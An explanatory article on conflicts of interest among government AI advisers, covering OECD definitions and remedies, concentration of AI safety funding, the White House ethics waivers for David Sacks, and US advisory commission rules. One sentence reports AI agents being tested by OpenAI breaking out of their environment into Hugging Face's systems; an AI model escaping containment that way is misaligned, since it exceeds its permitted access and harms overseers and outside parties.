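# Conflicts of interest among government advisers on AI safety

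## What counts as a conflict of interest, and how it can be handled

Governments and international bodies consult outside experts on questions about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), such as whether a new model could help someone build a weapon, which tests a company should run before a release, and how strict the law should be. Many of these experts draw a salary from an AI company, own shares in one, run an organisation that depends on grants, or have a relative with a stake in the answer. A person has a conflict of interest when a private interest like these could affect, or reasonably appear to affect, how they carry out a public duty. Having a conflict of interest does not imply that the person has done anything wrong.

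### Actual, potential and perceived conflicts

The standard international definition comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy democracies. The OECD (2003) defines a conflict of interest as a conflict between an official's public duty and private interests, where those interests "could improperly influence the performance of their official duties". Once an interest has actually had that influence on a decision, the OECD calls it misconduct, abuse of office or corruption instead. The OECD (2026) reported to its governing Council that all its members and Peru adhere to the 2003 text, and that it needs no revision in the short to medium term.

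A conflict of interest can be actual, potential, or apparent (also called perceived). An adviser who owns shares in a company that makes AI chips has an actual conflict if she is now advising on chip exports. The conflict is potential if she works on software for schools but may move to chip exports next year. It is only apparent if she sold the shares long ago but a newspaper still lists her as an owner, because it looks as though a private interest could sway her when none can.

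Definitions differ in how much weight they give to the appearance of a conflict. In 2003 the OECD distinguished apparent conflicts from actual ones. The Victorian Public Sector Commission's *Definition*, which applies to public servants in the Australian state of Victoria, covers any private interest that could "reasonably be seen to influence" their work. *Identifying, managing and preventing conflict of interest*, a presentation by an OECD anti-corruption official (Johnsøn 2026), also includes perceived conflicts among those that need active management. The broader definition suits advisers better, because outsiders can rarely find out what influenced a piece of advice.

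The OECD wrote its guidelines mainly for ministers, civil servants and other public officials, but it also told governments to look for conflicts in advance when they bring people from business or non-profit organisations onto advisory bodies.

### Four kinds of interest

Besides money, the OECD's list of private interests includes debts, affiliations with companies and non-profit organisations, membership of professional or political bodies, and ties to family or household. Most of these interests fall into four kinds.

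A financial interest is a stake in money or property, such as salary, shares, fees or options. In a hypothetical case, a government asks an engineer how large an AI model should be before its maker must report it, and he holds options in a start-up whose next model is just above the threshold under discussion.

Professional interests concern a career or a reputation. Suppose a professor has spent ten years on one method of testing models for dangerous abilities, and a ministry asks her whether to make that method compulsory. A yes would improve her reputation, even though she owns nothing that would rise in value. Talks about a future job are also a professional interest, and the OECD notes that people widely regard it as a conflict when an official negotiates a future job before leaving office.

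Some advisers owe a duty to an organisation as well as to the public, which gives them an institutional interest. The Victorian commission calls a clash between the two duties a "conflict of duty". For example, the director of a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities or behaviour might advise a parliament on whether the law should require outside testing. If it did, his organisation would gain years of work, though his own pay would stay the same. He would also have an institutional interest if his organisation depended on a foundation that campaigns for such a law.

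A personal interest arises from a relationship. For example, an adviser might help choose which company's model the civil service will use while her brother leads the safety team at one of the bidders.

An adviser can have more than one kind of conflict at once. A researcher on leave from an AI company may own shares in it (financial), have a job there to return to (professional) and have a partner who still works there (personal). A remedy that deals with the shares does not address the conflict created by the partner's job.

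### Why a belief is usually not an interest

Conflict-of-interest rules usually don't cover an adviser's beliefs about AI, such as that it could kill everyone, or that such fears are overblown and regulation will do more harm than the technology. One reason is that the government is asking for the adviser's view, and anyone who has studied AI risk for long will have one. Another is that a belief alone doesn't give an adviser a reason to recommend something other than what he thinks is true, as owning shares does. The usual remedies, such as selling the shares, also don't work for beliefs.

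The OECD's text leaves some room for dispute about whether beliefs count as interests. It says decisions should not suffer from the "religious, professional, party-political" or other alignments of the person who makes them, which sounds like a rule about belief. But its list of interests includes affiliations with political bodies and obligations to religious groups, and omits opinions. Going by the list, an adviser would have to declare membership of a group but not agreement with its beliefs.

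People who would count beliefs as conflicts of interest can point to how closely belief, work and money are connected in this field. Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* traces the field to a few small intellectual communities. The best known is effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. The paper also reports the criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture". If one set of donors mostly funds people who share an outlook, and a government then picks its panel from among those people, the panel would lean one way even if no member's declaration of interests showed a conflict.

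Concern about advisers' strong beliefs on AI risk is fair, but it is mostly about the makeup of the panel and can be addressed by appointing people who disagree. Disqualifying advisers for their beliefs would exclude sceptics of AI risk as well as people alarmed by it, leaving only those who had never thought about it. A more useful test is what an adviser would lose by changing his mind. If he would lose his post, his grant or his standing among colleagues, and not just some pride, he has a professional or institutional interest as well as a belief, and can declare it.

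### Five responses

Under the OECD's test, managers decide whether an interest matters by asking whether a reasonable person who knew the relevant facts would be likely to think the organisation's integrity was at risk. If so, there are five common responses, listed here roughly from mildest to most severe.

Disclosure means that the adviser submits a written declaration of interests, which may be confidential or public. The OECD holds that an internal declaration can be enough, and that publication becomes more appropriate the more senior the official. As an example of disclosure from journalism, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* mentions the foundation Coefficient Giving and notes in brackets that it is the publication's main funder. Disclosure removes the secrecy but leaves the interest in place, which is why the OECD insists that declaring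 an interest does not in itself resolve a conflict. Psychologists have tested in experiments whether people who learn of an interest then discount the advice by the right amount.

Someone also needs to check the declarations. According to the OECD's *Anti-Corruption and Integrity Outlook 2026* (2026), countries on average meet 85% of the OECD's criteria for written rules on conflicts of interest, but 42% of its criteria for practice. Only 21% of countries had verified at least 60% of the declarations officials filed over the latest two full years. These figures cover public officials in general, and there is little reason to expect closer checks on part-time advisers.

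Recusal goes further, because the adviser stands aside from a particular discussion or decision. He may leave the room, abstain from the vote, or stop receiving the papers. This removes his direct influence on that matter, but he keeps the interest and any influence he had earlier, when he helped set the agenda or talked with colleagues. The OECD recommends recusal for conflicts that seldom recur and a change of duties for those that recur often. This approach is hard to apply to AI advice. If an employee of a leading AI company sits on a general AI safety panel, nearly every agenda item affects his employer, so recusing himself each time would leave him little to do.

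Divestiture means that the adviser sells the asset or gives it up. A blind trust, whose owner cannot see or direct what it holds, is a weaker measure. Divestiture works very well for shares, but it can't remove conflicts that come from friendships, reputations or hopes of a future job. Even for financial interests, the result depends on how it is done. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, invested in the AI company Anthropic in 2021. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main donors behind Coefficient Giving. According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, they moved the Anthropic stake into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025, partly to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". By mid-November of that year the stake was worth an estimated $500 million. The couple gave up the prospect of private profit, but this was not a full divestiture, because the stake still gains value when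 Anthropic does and the proceeds are to go into their philanthropy. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) describes a similar, later pledge to give the charity some of Coefficient Giving's gains from such holdings.

A waiver is official written permission to take part in a matter despite a conflict that would otherwise bar the adviser. Although it is lenient, it comes late on a scale of severity because it presupposes a rule strict enough to keep the adviser out. It removes the legal obstacle but leaves the adviser in place with the same interest. It can also create a written record of how a named official weighed that interest against the need for the adviser. The OECD's list of remedies doesn't include waivers, but United States law allows them, and the White House used this option for its AI adviser David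 Sacks.

Finally, exclusion keeps a person off the advisory body or requires them to resign from it. The OECD calls for resignation from office when a serious conflict can't be resolved any other way. Exclusion removes the person's interest from the panel, but the panel also loses their knowledge. They can still testify, publish and lobby. Much depends on how the appointing body words its rule. If the rule bars anyone paid by a company but doesn't cover grants, the empty seats may go to people who depend on a foundation for funding.

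### Where the expertise and the money sit

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI models. Their staff know things that nobody else does, such as how an unreleased model behaves or what went wrong in a training run. Outsiders depend on them for this information, as an incident in July 2026 showed. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their closed environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited outside researchers to find out what had happened. One from Redwood Research and two from METR, both non-profit research groups, spent six days on its premises, as TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) reports.

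Redwood depends on philanthropy, as do many other groups that study AI risk from outside the companies. AI safety philanthropy, meaning the foundations and donors that fund work on reducing severe risks from advanced AI, is a small field with one very large funder, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025). By its own totals in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and training people for the field. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone and expects to pass $1 billion for the year.

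Some single grants are large enough to shape an organisation. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research group, and its grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress.

The other funders give far less. Coefficient Giving's figures in the table are its own. The rest come from the *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a forum post whose compiler estimated many of them.

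| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 351 | over 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |

The numbers are rough. Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* reports a figure of over $50 million for 2025, and the bulletin puts Coefficient Giving at $400 million for that year. On either figure for Coefficient Giving, it supplied about 70% of the bulletin's total for 2025. Most of that money came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion to all its causes in 2025, and Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, writes that just over $200 million came from other donors.

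Company money and safety money have never come from entirely separate places, which makes it harder for one to check the other. Campos and Schiff recall that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded one of the first institutes to study the risk of extinction from AI, introduced the founders of DeepMind to his institute's lead donor, Peter Thiel, who became DeepMind's first investor. The overlap is now growing. The OpenAI Foundation, which expects to be among the largest safety funders this year, owns a large stake in OpenAI. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. TNW concludes that if the price of AI shares fell, the budget for examining AI companies would fall too. That forecast is about the next wave of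 donors, since Coefficient Giving's money has so far come overwhelmingly from a Facebook fortune.

### Expertise against detachment

The people who know most about advanced AI often work for a developer, or used to and still hold its shares. Many of the specialists outside the companies owe their jobs to a few donors with firm views on policy. Strict rules would give a government a more detached panel, but its members might not know what to ask. The OECD warned in 2003 that too strict an approach may deter people from seeking public office. Its web summary, *Conflict of interest*, describes those who would stay away as "experienced and competent candidates".

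Governments might avoid some conflicts of interest by training their own experts. But Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, told an interviewer that the American and British state institutes for AI safety have struggled to keep staff, and that philanthropy can fill the gap until regulators are ready. He may be right about the staff, but he has a conflict of interest in recommending philanthropy, because he leads the foundation that would fill the gap.

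Officials can ease this dilemma by using experts' knowledge without giving them power over the decision. For example, a panel can question a company's engineer in public for a day without letting her vote or help write the draft. But officials who cannot follow the technical argument will struggle to notice when a witness has slanted it, and the witness then effectively makes the decision.

How well a government has handled a particular case depends on what interest the adviser had, what kind it was, to whom the adviser disclosed it, and whether the public could see the declaration. It also depends on who judged whether the interest mattered, whether that person had a stake too, and whether the adviser then stood aside, sold the asset, got a waiver, left, or carried on as before. The same facts matter whether the interest is a foundation grant or a company salary.

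## David Sacks and the waivers for a White House AI adviser

David Sacks, a venture capitalist from San Francisco, began advising President Trump on AI and cryptocurrency in January 2025. He remained a partner at Craft Ventures, an investment firm he co-founded that owns stakes in hundreds of technology companies. American law makes it a crime for an official to work on certain matters that affect his own investments, unless an exception applies. The White House therefore gave Sacks two waivers, one for digital assets such as cryptocurrencies and one for AI.

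### What the criminal statute forbids

The law is 18 U.S.C. 208, *Acts affecting a personal financial interest*. An official breaks it only if several conditions are all met. The federal regulation *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009) explains each condition with examples.

First, the person must be an officer or employee of the executive branch. Part-time and unpaid officials count, so the statute applied to Sacks even though he took no government salary.

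An official breaks the law only if he also takes part "personally and substantially". He takes part personally if he does the work himself or directly supervises someone who does. His part is substantial if it matters to the outcome, even if somebody else makes the decision. Giving advice can be enough, which is why the statute covers advisers. In one of the official examples, a personnel specialist owns $20,000 of shares in a company that her agency is investigating. She does not break the law by telling the investigators how many staff they may hire, because her help is peripheral to the investigation.

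The work must concern a "particular matter", meaning one that focuses on specific people or a distinct, identifiable class of people. A regulation for meat-packing plants qualifies. In a bill to reform all of health care, a section that limits drug prices also qualifies, because it focuses on drug companies. The bill as a whole is too broad, as is a safety rule for every employer in the country. Some particular matters involve specific parties, as a contract or lawsuit does. Others, like the meat-packing regulation, are "of general applicability".

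The matter must have a direct and predictable effect on a financial interest that the official knows about. An effect is direct if there is a close causal link, but not if it depends on speculative events or comes only through the general economy. It is predictable if there is a real possibility of gain or loss, whatever the amount.

According to the government's summary, *18 U.S.C. § 208*, the law counts an official's own interests and those of his spouse, minor children, general partners, any organisation he works for or helps to run, and anyone with whom he is negotiating about a job. The list does not include friends or former colleagues. A venture capitalist who stays at his firm therefore has to count the firm's interests too.

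A family connection to a company doesn't always create a financial interest. In another official example, a Justice Department lawyer's wife draws a salary from a company the department is suing. Section 208 lets him work on the case because she owns no shares in the company and the case is unlikely to affect her job, but a separate regulation on impartiality may still keep him off it.

### A worked example

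The Office of Government Ethics, which oversees these rules, can exempt interests that are too small or remote to matter. Its *Exemption Amendments Under 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)* (2002) raised the limit for shares from $5,000 to $15,000 in matters that involve specific parties. For matters of general applicability, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Exemptions Pursuant to 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)* allows an official to hold up to $25,000 in any one affected company and $50,000 in all of them together. Shares owned by the official's spouse and minor children count toward these limits. The limits cover only publicly traded shares, so they don't exempt even a small stake in a private start-up.

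Suppose an adviser owns $20,000 of shares in a publicly traded chip maker, and her husband owns equity in a private AI company.

| Matter | Her chip shares | Her husband's AI equity | May she take part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract with the chip maker | Above the $15,000 limit | Matters only if the contract directly affects his company | No |
| Rule for the whole chip industry | Below the $25,000 limit | No exemption if the rule directly affects his company | Only if it does not |
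| Broad national AI strategy | No particular matter | No particular matter | Yes |

She could work on the contract if she first sold $5,000 of the shares, provided the contract had no direct effect on her husband's company. The industry rule is harder to judge. A limit on chip exports might make chips cheaper for American AI companies, but only if chip makers cut their prices at home, which is probably too speculative to count as a direct effect. If the rule instead reserved a share of all chips for American AI developers, it would directly affect her husband's company, and she would have to recuse herself or get a waiver unless he sold his equity.

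Working on the strategy causes no legal difficulty as long as the discussion stays broad, and the regulations treat advice to the president on economic growth the same way. Once the drafting turns to a paragraph on export licences for chips or on what AI developers must report, the adviser is working on a particular matter and has to go through the test again. The statute therefore restricts work on a single contract more tightly than work on a national strategy, although the strategy could affect the value of her family's investments far more.

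### Temporary officials and the test for a waiver

Sacks was a special government employee, which the law defines as someone who performs temporary duties, paid or unpaid, for no more than 130 days in any 365-day period. Elizabeth Warren and seven other members of Congress pointed out in a letter to Sacks that such officials may take private pay for time they spend on government work, which regular employees may not (Senator Warren's office, 2025). The category is meant to let the government borrow experts for a while without making them give up their careers. Section 208 still applies to special government employees.

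A waiver under section 208(b)(1) lifts the prohibition for one person. The adviser must first describe the matter and fully disclose her interest to the official responsible for appointing her. Before she takes part, that official must decide in writing that the interest is "not so substantial as to be deemed likely to affect the integrity" of her work. The regulations suggest that he consider the value of the interest, its size relative to her other assets, how much discretion she will have, how sensitive the matter is and how much the government needs her. He should consult the Office of Government Ethics where practicable, but he doesn't need its consent.

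The test can favour the rich because it compares the financial interest with the adviser's wealth. A $1 million stake would be most of what many officials own, but at most 0.1% of a billionaire's wealth.

### The crypto waiver

Trump's team asked Sacks to join the administration after the 2024 election. He agreed on condition that he could keep working at Craft, according to The New York Times' *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself and His Friends* (2025), an investigation based on interviews and his disclosures. Sacks said on X that he planned to spend half his time in Washington and half in Silicon Valley.

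The White House's crypto waiver, dated 5 March 2025, covers "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry", as quoted in The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar*. That wording let Sacks work on a law for all issuers of a type of cryptocurrency, but not on a contract or an investigation involving one company he had invested in.

Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee (2025), listed the waiver's figures in a letter to the Office of Government Ethics that May. Sacks and Craft had sold more than $200 million of crypto assets, of which at least $85 million belonged to Sacks personally. Through Craft he kept hard-to-sell stakes in private crypto companies, which made up less than 3.8% of his investment assets. Fortune (2025) reported that the two main stakes were in BitGo, at about 2.5%, and Lightning Labs, at about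 1.1%. He also had money in funds that held digital assets or might buy them later. The White House acknowledged in the waiver that his work could change the value of his investments, but judged what he still held too small a part of his wealth to sway him.

The waiver gave percentages but no dollar amounts. Kathleen Clark, a government ethics specialist and law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, objected to this in Loizos (2025), *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service*. Her objection is sound, because a small percentage can be a large sum. If Sacks had investment assets of $1 billion, for example, 3.8% of them would be $38 million, about 1,500 times the $25,000 that an official may hold in one listed company without a waiver. The percentage also covers only his own wealth, whereas section 208 counts the interest of his firm, Craft, too. The Times found that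 Craft owned 7.8% of BitGo, worth more than $130 million at the company's 2023 valuation.

### The AI waiver and the figure of "over 99 percent"

The AI waiver is 39 pages long. The Times reports that Sacks received both waivers in March, but Loizos reports that the White House issued this one in June. The White House made the waiver public on Friday 13 June by posting it online, according to Axios (2025). If the Times is right, Sacks had been working under it for more than two months by then.

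The White House wrote in the waiver that Sacks and Craft were selling their stakes in large AI companies and the firms that run their data centres, including Meta, Amazon and Elon Musk's xAI. Sacks later said on his podcast that he had also sold a stake in Groq, which makes AI chips. According to Benzinga, he said he sold his xAI stake in February or March 2025, before he joined the administration. But he had started work around 20 January, so if those dates are right, he still owned part of xAI during his first weeks in office. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, told the Times that he stood aside from matters affecting his finances until he had sold the conflicting asset or received a waiver.

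The White House also said that Sacks had sold, or begun to sell, "over 99 percent" of the holdings that might put him in a conflict of interest. The figure includes unfinished sales, and it is a share of only the holdings that the White House thought might raise a concern, not of all his AI holdings.

The Times counted 708 technology investments that Sacks kept, directly or through Craft, including 20 in crypto and 449 in companies with ties to AI. The waiver labelled only 11 of those 449 as "A.I. Interests" and classed the other 438 as software or hardware. The White House explained this by saying that AI did not yet play a material part in the main business of many of the software companies, though it expected this to change for many of them.

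The percentage depends heavily on how the companies are labelled. It almost certainly measures value, not the number of companies, because the 11 "A.I. Interests" could be less than 1% of a count only if Sacks had started with more than 1,100. An investor might hold $100 million in AI giants, $500,000 in small companies labelled AI, and $100 million in start-ups labelled software, and then sell the giants. He would have sold 99.5% of his conflicting assets if the software companies don't count, but only about half if they do. Sacks's real proportions could be quite different, because the disclosures give no values for his remaining stakes.

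Neither count of AI companies is very satisfactory. The Times included firms that promote AI products or services on their websites, and by 2025 many software firms did that, including some that AI policy would barely affect. The White House's count of 11 is clearly too low. Forty-one of the companies have AI in their names, such as Resemble.AI and CrewAI, so the waiver must have classed at least 30 of them as something else. It also listed Palantir, a data analysis company that advertises "A.I.-Powered Automation for Every Decision", under "software as a service".

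### Did his work affect what he kept?

Sacks's best-known work was on chip exports. He argued inside the White House for lifting restrictions on foreign sales by Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and in May 2025 he negotiated a deal to send 500,000 American chips to the United Arab Emirates. In July he and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, urged Trump to allow chip sales to China, and Trump agreed. The Times cited analysts' estimates that Nvidia could gain as much as $200 billion in sales, and reported that some White House officials feared China would get access to the technology through the Emirates.

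This is weaker evidence of a conflict under section 208 than it sounds. The Times argued that wider use of Nvidia's chips would help Sacks's AI investments by making the industry grow, but it didn't report that he owned Nvidia shares. Section 208 requires a close causal link, and this chain is long. His spokeswoman, Jessica Hoffman, said that none of his holdings benefited from the Emirates deal. He and Huang had become close that spring, but the statute doesn't cover benefits to friends.

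The GENIUS Act, which Congress passed in July 2025, is a better example. It regulates stablecoins, cryptocurrencies meant to hold a constant price of one dollar. Sacks promoted the bill on television and worked to get it through Congress. BitGo provides services to companies that issue stablecoins, and after the vote it advertised that its service "fit perfectly" with the new rules. In September it filed to sell shares to the public. Craft had sold its entire stake in BitGo by July 2026, according to the Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a critical profile from a group that tracks corporate influence on government.

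Hoffman replied that the act "contained no specific benefit for BitGo". That may be true, but it doesn't settle whether there was a conflict, because a law for a whole industry can also be a particular matter. The White House evidently recognized this, since its crypto waiver covered such matters. These facts don't establish how much of BitGo's value came from the act, or whether Sacks would have opposed the bill if he had no financial stake.

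The AI Action Plan of July 2025, which Sacks helped to draft, contains more than 90 policy proposals. As a whole, the plan is probably too broad to be a particular matter. Its support for American-made military drones is narrower, and Sacks had stakes in Anduril, Firestorm Labs and Swarm Aero, three defence start-ups that make drones and other products. In September, Anduril announced a $159 million Army contract for night vision goggles. The company said it had worked with the Army before the plan existed, and the Times reported no role for Sacks in the award.

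In December 2025 Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that it considered too burdensome. Alabama Public Radio's *Trump's AI adviser faces questions over use of position* (2025), an NPR broadcast, calls Sacks the architect of that order. The investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm lobbied for the change, had argued that a patchwork of 50 state laws was "a startup killer". If Andreessen was right, Sacks had a good deal to gain from the order through his investments in hundreds of start-ups. He may well have favoured it anyway, as many people without such investments did.

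Sacks also had financial interests that selling shares couldn't remove. He co-hosts *All-In*, a podcast that runs its own conference. The Times estimated the conference's ticket sales at $21 million in 2025, up from $15 million the year before. Sacks had planned for *All-In* to be the sole host of the July event where Trump presented the Action Plan, but Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, insisted on a second host. The podcast offered sponsors access to a private reception for $1 million each. Hoffman said that the reception never took place, that the podcast lost money on the event, and that Sacks had given up its AI and crypto sponsorship revenue. He could still share in income from tickets and a branded tequila.

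### Critics, replies and the force of a waiver

Clark called the documents "sham ethics waivers" in *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025), an NPR report published by Michigan Public. In her view, they lacked objective analysis and were meant to let Sacks profit from his position. NPR noted that special government employees often receive waivers, but Clark considered the breadth of these highly unusual. The campaign group Public Citizen called for his resignation in *David Sacks’ Financial Conflicts Mean He Can No Longer Credibly Serve*.

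Sacks denied that he was profiting. He said on his podcast that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of promising investments and that the job had "cost me a lot of money". He pointed out that xAI later raised money at twice its previous valuation, which gives his claim some support. He hired a defamation law firm while the Times was preparing its article, and the paper stood by its reporting. Fortune (2025) listed Sam Altman of OpenAI among the technology executives who defended him. These executives know his work well, but several also run companies that his policies affect.

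Sacks's loss on xAI was a real sacrifice, but an adviser who loses money on the shares he sells can still have a reason to favour policies that raise the value of the assets he keeps. Sacks's public filings omit the values of his remaining stakes and the dates of his sales, both of which are needed to work out whether he came out ahead overall.

His other defence was that ethics officials had told him what to sell. According to Hoffman, the Office of Government Ethics decided he should sell his holdings in some types of AI company and not others. Sacks said the office had approved his waivers and found no conflicts among his firm's investments. If the office did give that advice, he was entitled to rely on it, and much of the criticism should be directed at the officials instead of him.

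"Approved" overstates the office's role, however. The crypto waiver stated that the White House had consulted the office, and that the decision lay "within the sound discretion of the agency", which here meant the White House. In May, Warren asked the office whether it had supported the waiver. She also asked it to publish Sacks's confidential financial disclosure form, because outsiders couldn't check the waiver's figures without it. Trump had fired the office's Senate-confirmed director about a month before the White House signed the crypto waiver, so the office's support would have carried less weight than usual. The people who decided that Sacks's interests were acceptable worked for the president, who had chosen Sacks and wanted the policies he was promoting.

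Clark compared the waivers to "a presidential pardon in advance". A valid waiver does let an official do things that would otherwise be a crime, but it prevents an offence from arising rather than forgiving one. It protects the adviser only if he disclosed his interests fully and stays within its terms. It doesn't protect him in matters or holdings it doesn't cover, or against other laws, such as those on bribery.

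A valid waiver therefore shows that the responsible official knew about certain interests and judged them unlikely to affect the adviser's integrity. The adviser still had a conflict, or he wouldn't have needed the waiver. The waiver also doesn't show that the official judged correctly or that the advice was good. Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist who opposes Sacks on AI, told NPR that "my bigger problem is his judgment," an objection that divestiture would not have resolved.

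### Counting to 130 days

The White House justified its lenient treatment of Sacks partly on the grounds that his job was temporary. In the crypto waiver it noted that the rules for special government employees assume they serve "on a temporary basis". By the summer of 2025 members of Congress doubted that he was temporary. Warren and her colleagues calculated that he would have reached 130 days on 29 May if he had worked every calendar day since the inauguration, or on 25 July if he had worked every business day. Their letter was dated 17 September, the administration's 167th business day.

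Craft replied that Sacks split his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under the limit. The White House said it counted only the days he worked as AI and crypto adviser, which is close to the official method. Under Office of Government Ethics guidance cited in the letter, a day counts if the official is paid for it or performs more than trivial tasks, wherever he is, so a day in California with one serious meeting about chip exports would count.

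If Sacks split a five-day week evenly between the White House and Craft, he would work two and a half government days a week, or exactly the limit of 130 over 52 weeks. At that rate he would have used about 84 days by the date of the letter, but only if he did almost no government work on his Craft days. The letter asked for a list of the days he had worked, the name of whoever was counting them, and whether he took meetings or answered emails for the White House while in California. The number of days was not public, so outsiders could not confirm either side's version.

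Working more days than allowed wouldn't automatically have made Sacks's earlier work illegal, because temporary status depends on how long the government expects someone to serve. But it would have made classifying him as temporary for a second year harder to justify. Some members of Congress have since proposed bills to tighten the rules for this status.

### After the first year

Sources disagree about Sacks's departure as AI and crypto czar in 2026. On 25 March, the White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026) named the first members of the president's science council, with Sacks as a co-chair. Trump had planned since December 2024 to put him in charge of the council. A senior presidential adviser told Fox Business that Sacks would also keep his old duties and "will always be" the AI and crypto czar (*Trump names David Sacks co-chair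 of tech advisory council*). By July, however, the Revolving Door Project was describing him as the former czar.

Sacks was still advising in September 2026, when CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* called him a top Trump adviser on AI. He told the network that fear of the technology was "becoming a panic". A waiver covers only the duties and interests it describes, so his two 2025 waivers would protect him in the council post only if their wording includes it. Otherwise he would need a new waiver for any particular matter that affects what he or Craft still owns.

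## Company executives on US advisory commissions

Sacks was a single adviser working mostly out of public view. Congress and presidents also take advice on AI from commissions of a dozen or more outsiders, many of them company executives. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 usually also applies to these commissions, and their members can receive a more generous kind of waiver.

### What the Federal Advisory Committee Act requires

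The act covers almost any committee, board, panel or task force that Congress, the president or an agency sets up to get collective advice, as long as at least one member comes from outside the government. It does not cover a meeting where an official asks executives for their individual opinions without seeking a common position.

The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires a committee's membership to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the committee's functions, and special interests must not improperly influence its advice. The act sets no quotas, and courts have disagreed about whether anyone can sue to enforce the balance requirement.

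The duty of openness is more specific, and requires a committee to announce its meetings, let the public attend, keep minutes and make its papers available. For example, the Department of Energy's *President’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST)* (2024) announced a two-hour online meeting of the president's science council and where the public could watch it. A committee may close a meeting to discuss secrets. Subcommittees that report to the full committee can usually meet in private too. This is a large gap, because subcommittees do most of the science council's work, according to Scientific American.

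### Employees and representatives

Outside members of a committee are normally either special government employees or representative members. Special government employees are there to give their own best judgement, and section 208, the criminal conflict-of-interest law, applies to them. Representative members speak for an outside group, such as chip makers or a trade union. The conflict rules for employees don't apply to them, and they don't file financial reports.

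This exemption makes sense when everyone knows whose side the representative is on and the other sides also have seats. It makes much less sense if the government wants a chief executive's neutral judgement but labels the executive a representative to avoid applying the ethics rules. The Office of Government Ethics tells agencies to base the label on the role the member will actually play.

### Waivers that weigh need against conflict

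Section 208(b)(3) provides a separate waiver for special government employees on committees under the Federal Advisory Committee Act. The official responsible for the appointment reviews the member's financial report and certifies in writing that the need for the member's services outweighs the potential for a conflict of interest. Unlike the ordinary waiver that Sacks received, this one doesn't require the interest to be small, so even a member with a very large interest can receive it if the government's need is great enough.

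The Office of Government Ethics has also exempted some interests that come from a committee member's outside job. A member may work on a rule that affects her employer along with the rest of its industry, as long as the rule has no special effect on that employer. The exemption doesn't cover shares she owns in the company.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia joined the president's science council in 2026. If he serves as a special government employee and the council takes up a rule on chip exports, his Nvidia shares would bar him from taking part without a waiver, because they are worth far more than the $25,000 limit for industry-wide rules. His salary alone might not bar him, although a rule on the most advanced chips would affect Nvidia more than almost any other company. An ordinary waiver would be hard to defend because the shares make up most of his fortune. A (b)(3) waiver would be easier to defend,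 because the official granting it could admit that the conflict was serious and still conclude that the council needed the head of the leading AI chip maker. If Huang were a representative member, he wouldn't need a waiver.

The statute sets no standard for weighing the need for a member against the member's conflict of interest, and the official who decides is often the one who wanted the member on the commission. Anyone may ask for a copy of the waiver, but the agency can remove some of the financial details.

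### Why members' financial reports are usually confidential

High-level officials file public financial reports, while some less senior employees may file confidential ones, as House Oversight Democrats (2025) explained in a letter seeking Elon Musk's disclosures. Most committee members who are special government employees file confidential reports because they serve only a few days a year. In general, a special government employee must file publicly only if she is expected to work more than 60 days in a year and her post is above a certain pay level.

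Part-time advisers' financial disclosure forms are kept confidential because these advisers have less power than full-time officials, and many would refuse an unpaid post if it meant publishing their family's finances. An ethics officer reads each form, but outsiders can't tell whether the officer missed something or whether a member should have stood aside.

Confidentiality matters more for venture capitalists, whose private investments can be very hard to trace, than for the heads of listed companies, whom securities law already requires to publish their holdings in their own firms.

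### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 to advise it and the president on AI and defence. The chair was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google who was still on the board of its parent company, Alphabet, when the commission began work. Executives from Google, Oracle, Amazon and Microsoft were among the other 14 members. These companies compete for defence contracts, so they stood to gain if the government bought more AI.

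*Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) reports that Schmidt's financial disclosure was 38 pages long, far longer than those of the other commissioners. Winters was a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group that asked for the commission's records. The government withheld the whole disclosure, as the law required if it was the usual confidential form. The page count shows that Schmidt's finances were complicated, but not which of his interests overlapped with the commission's work.

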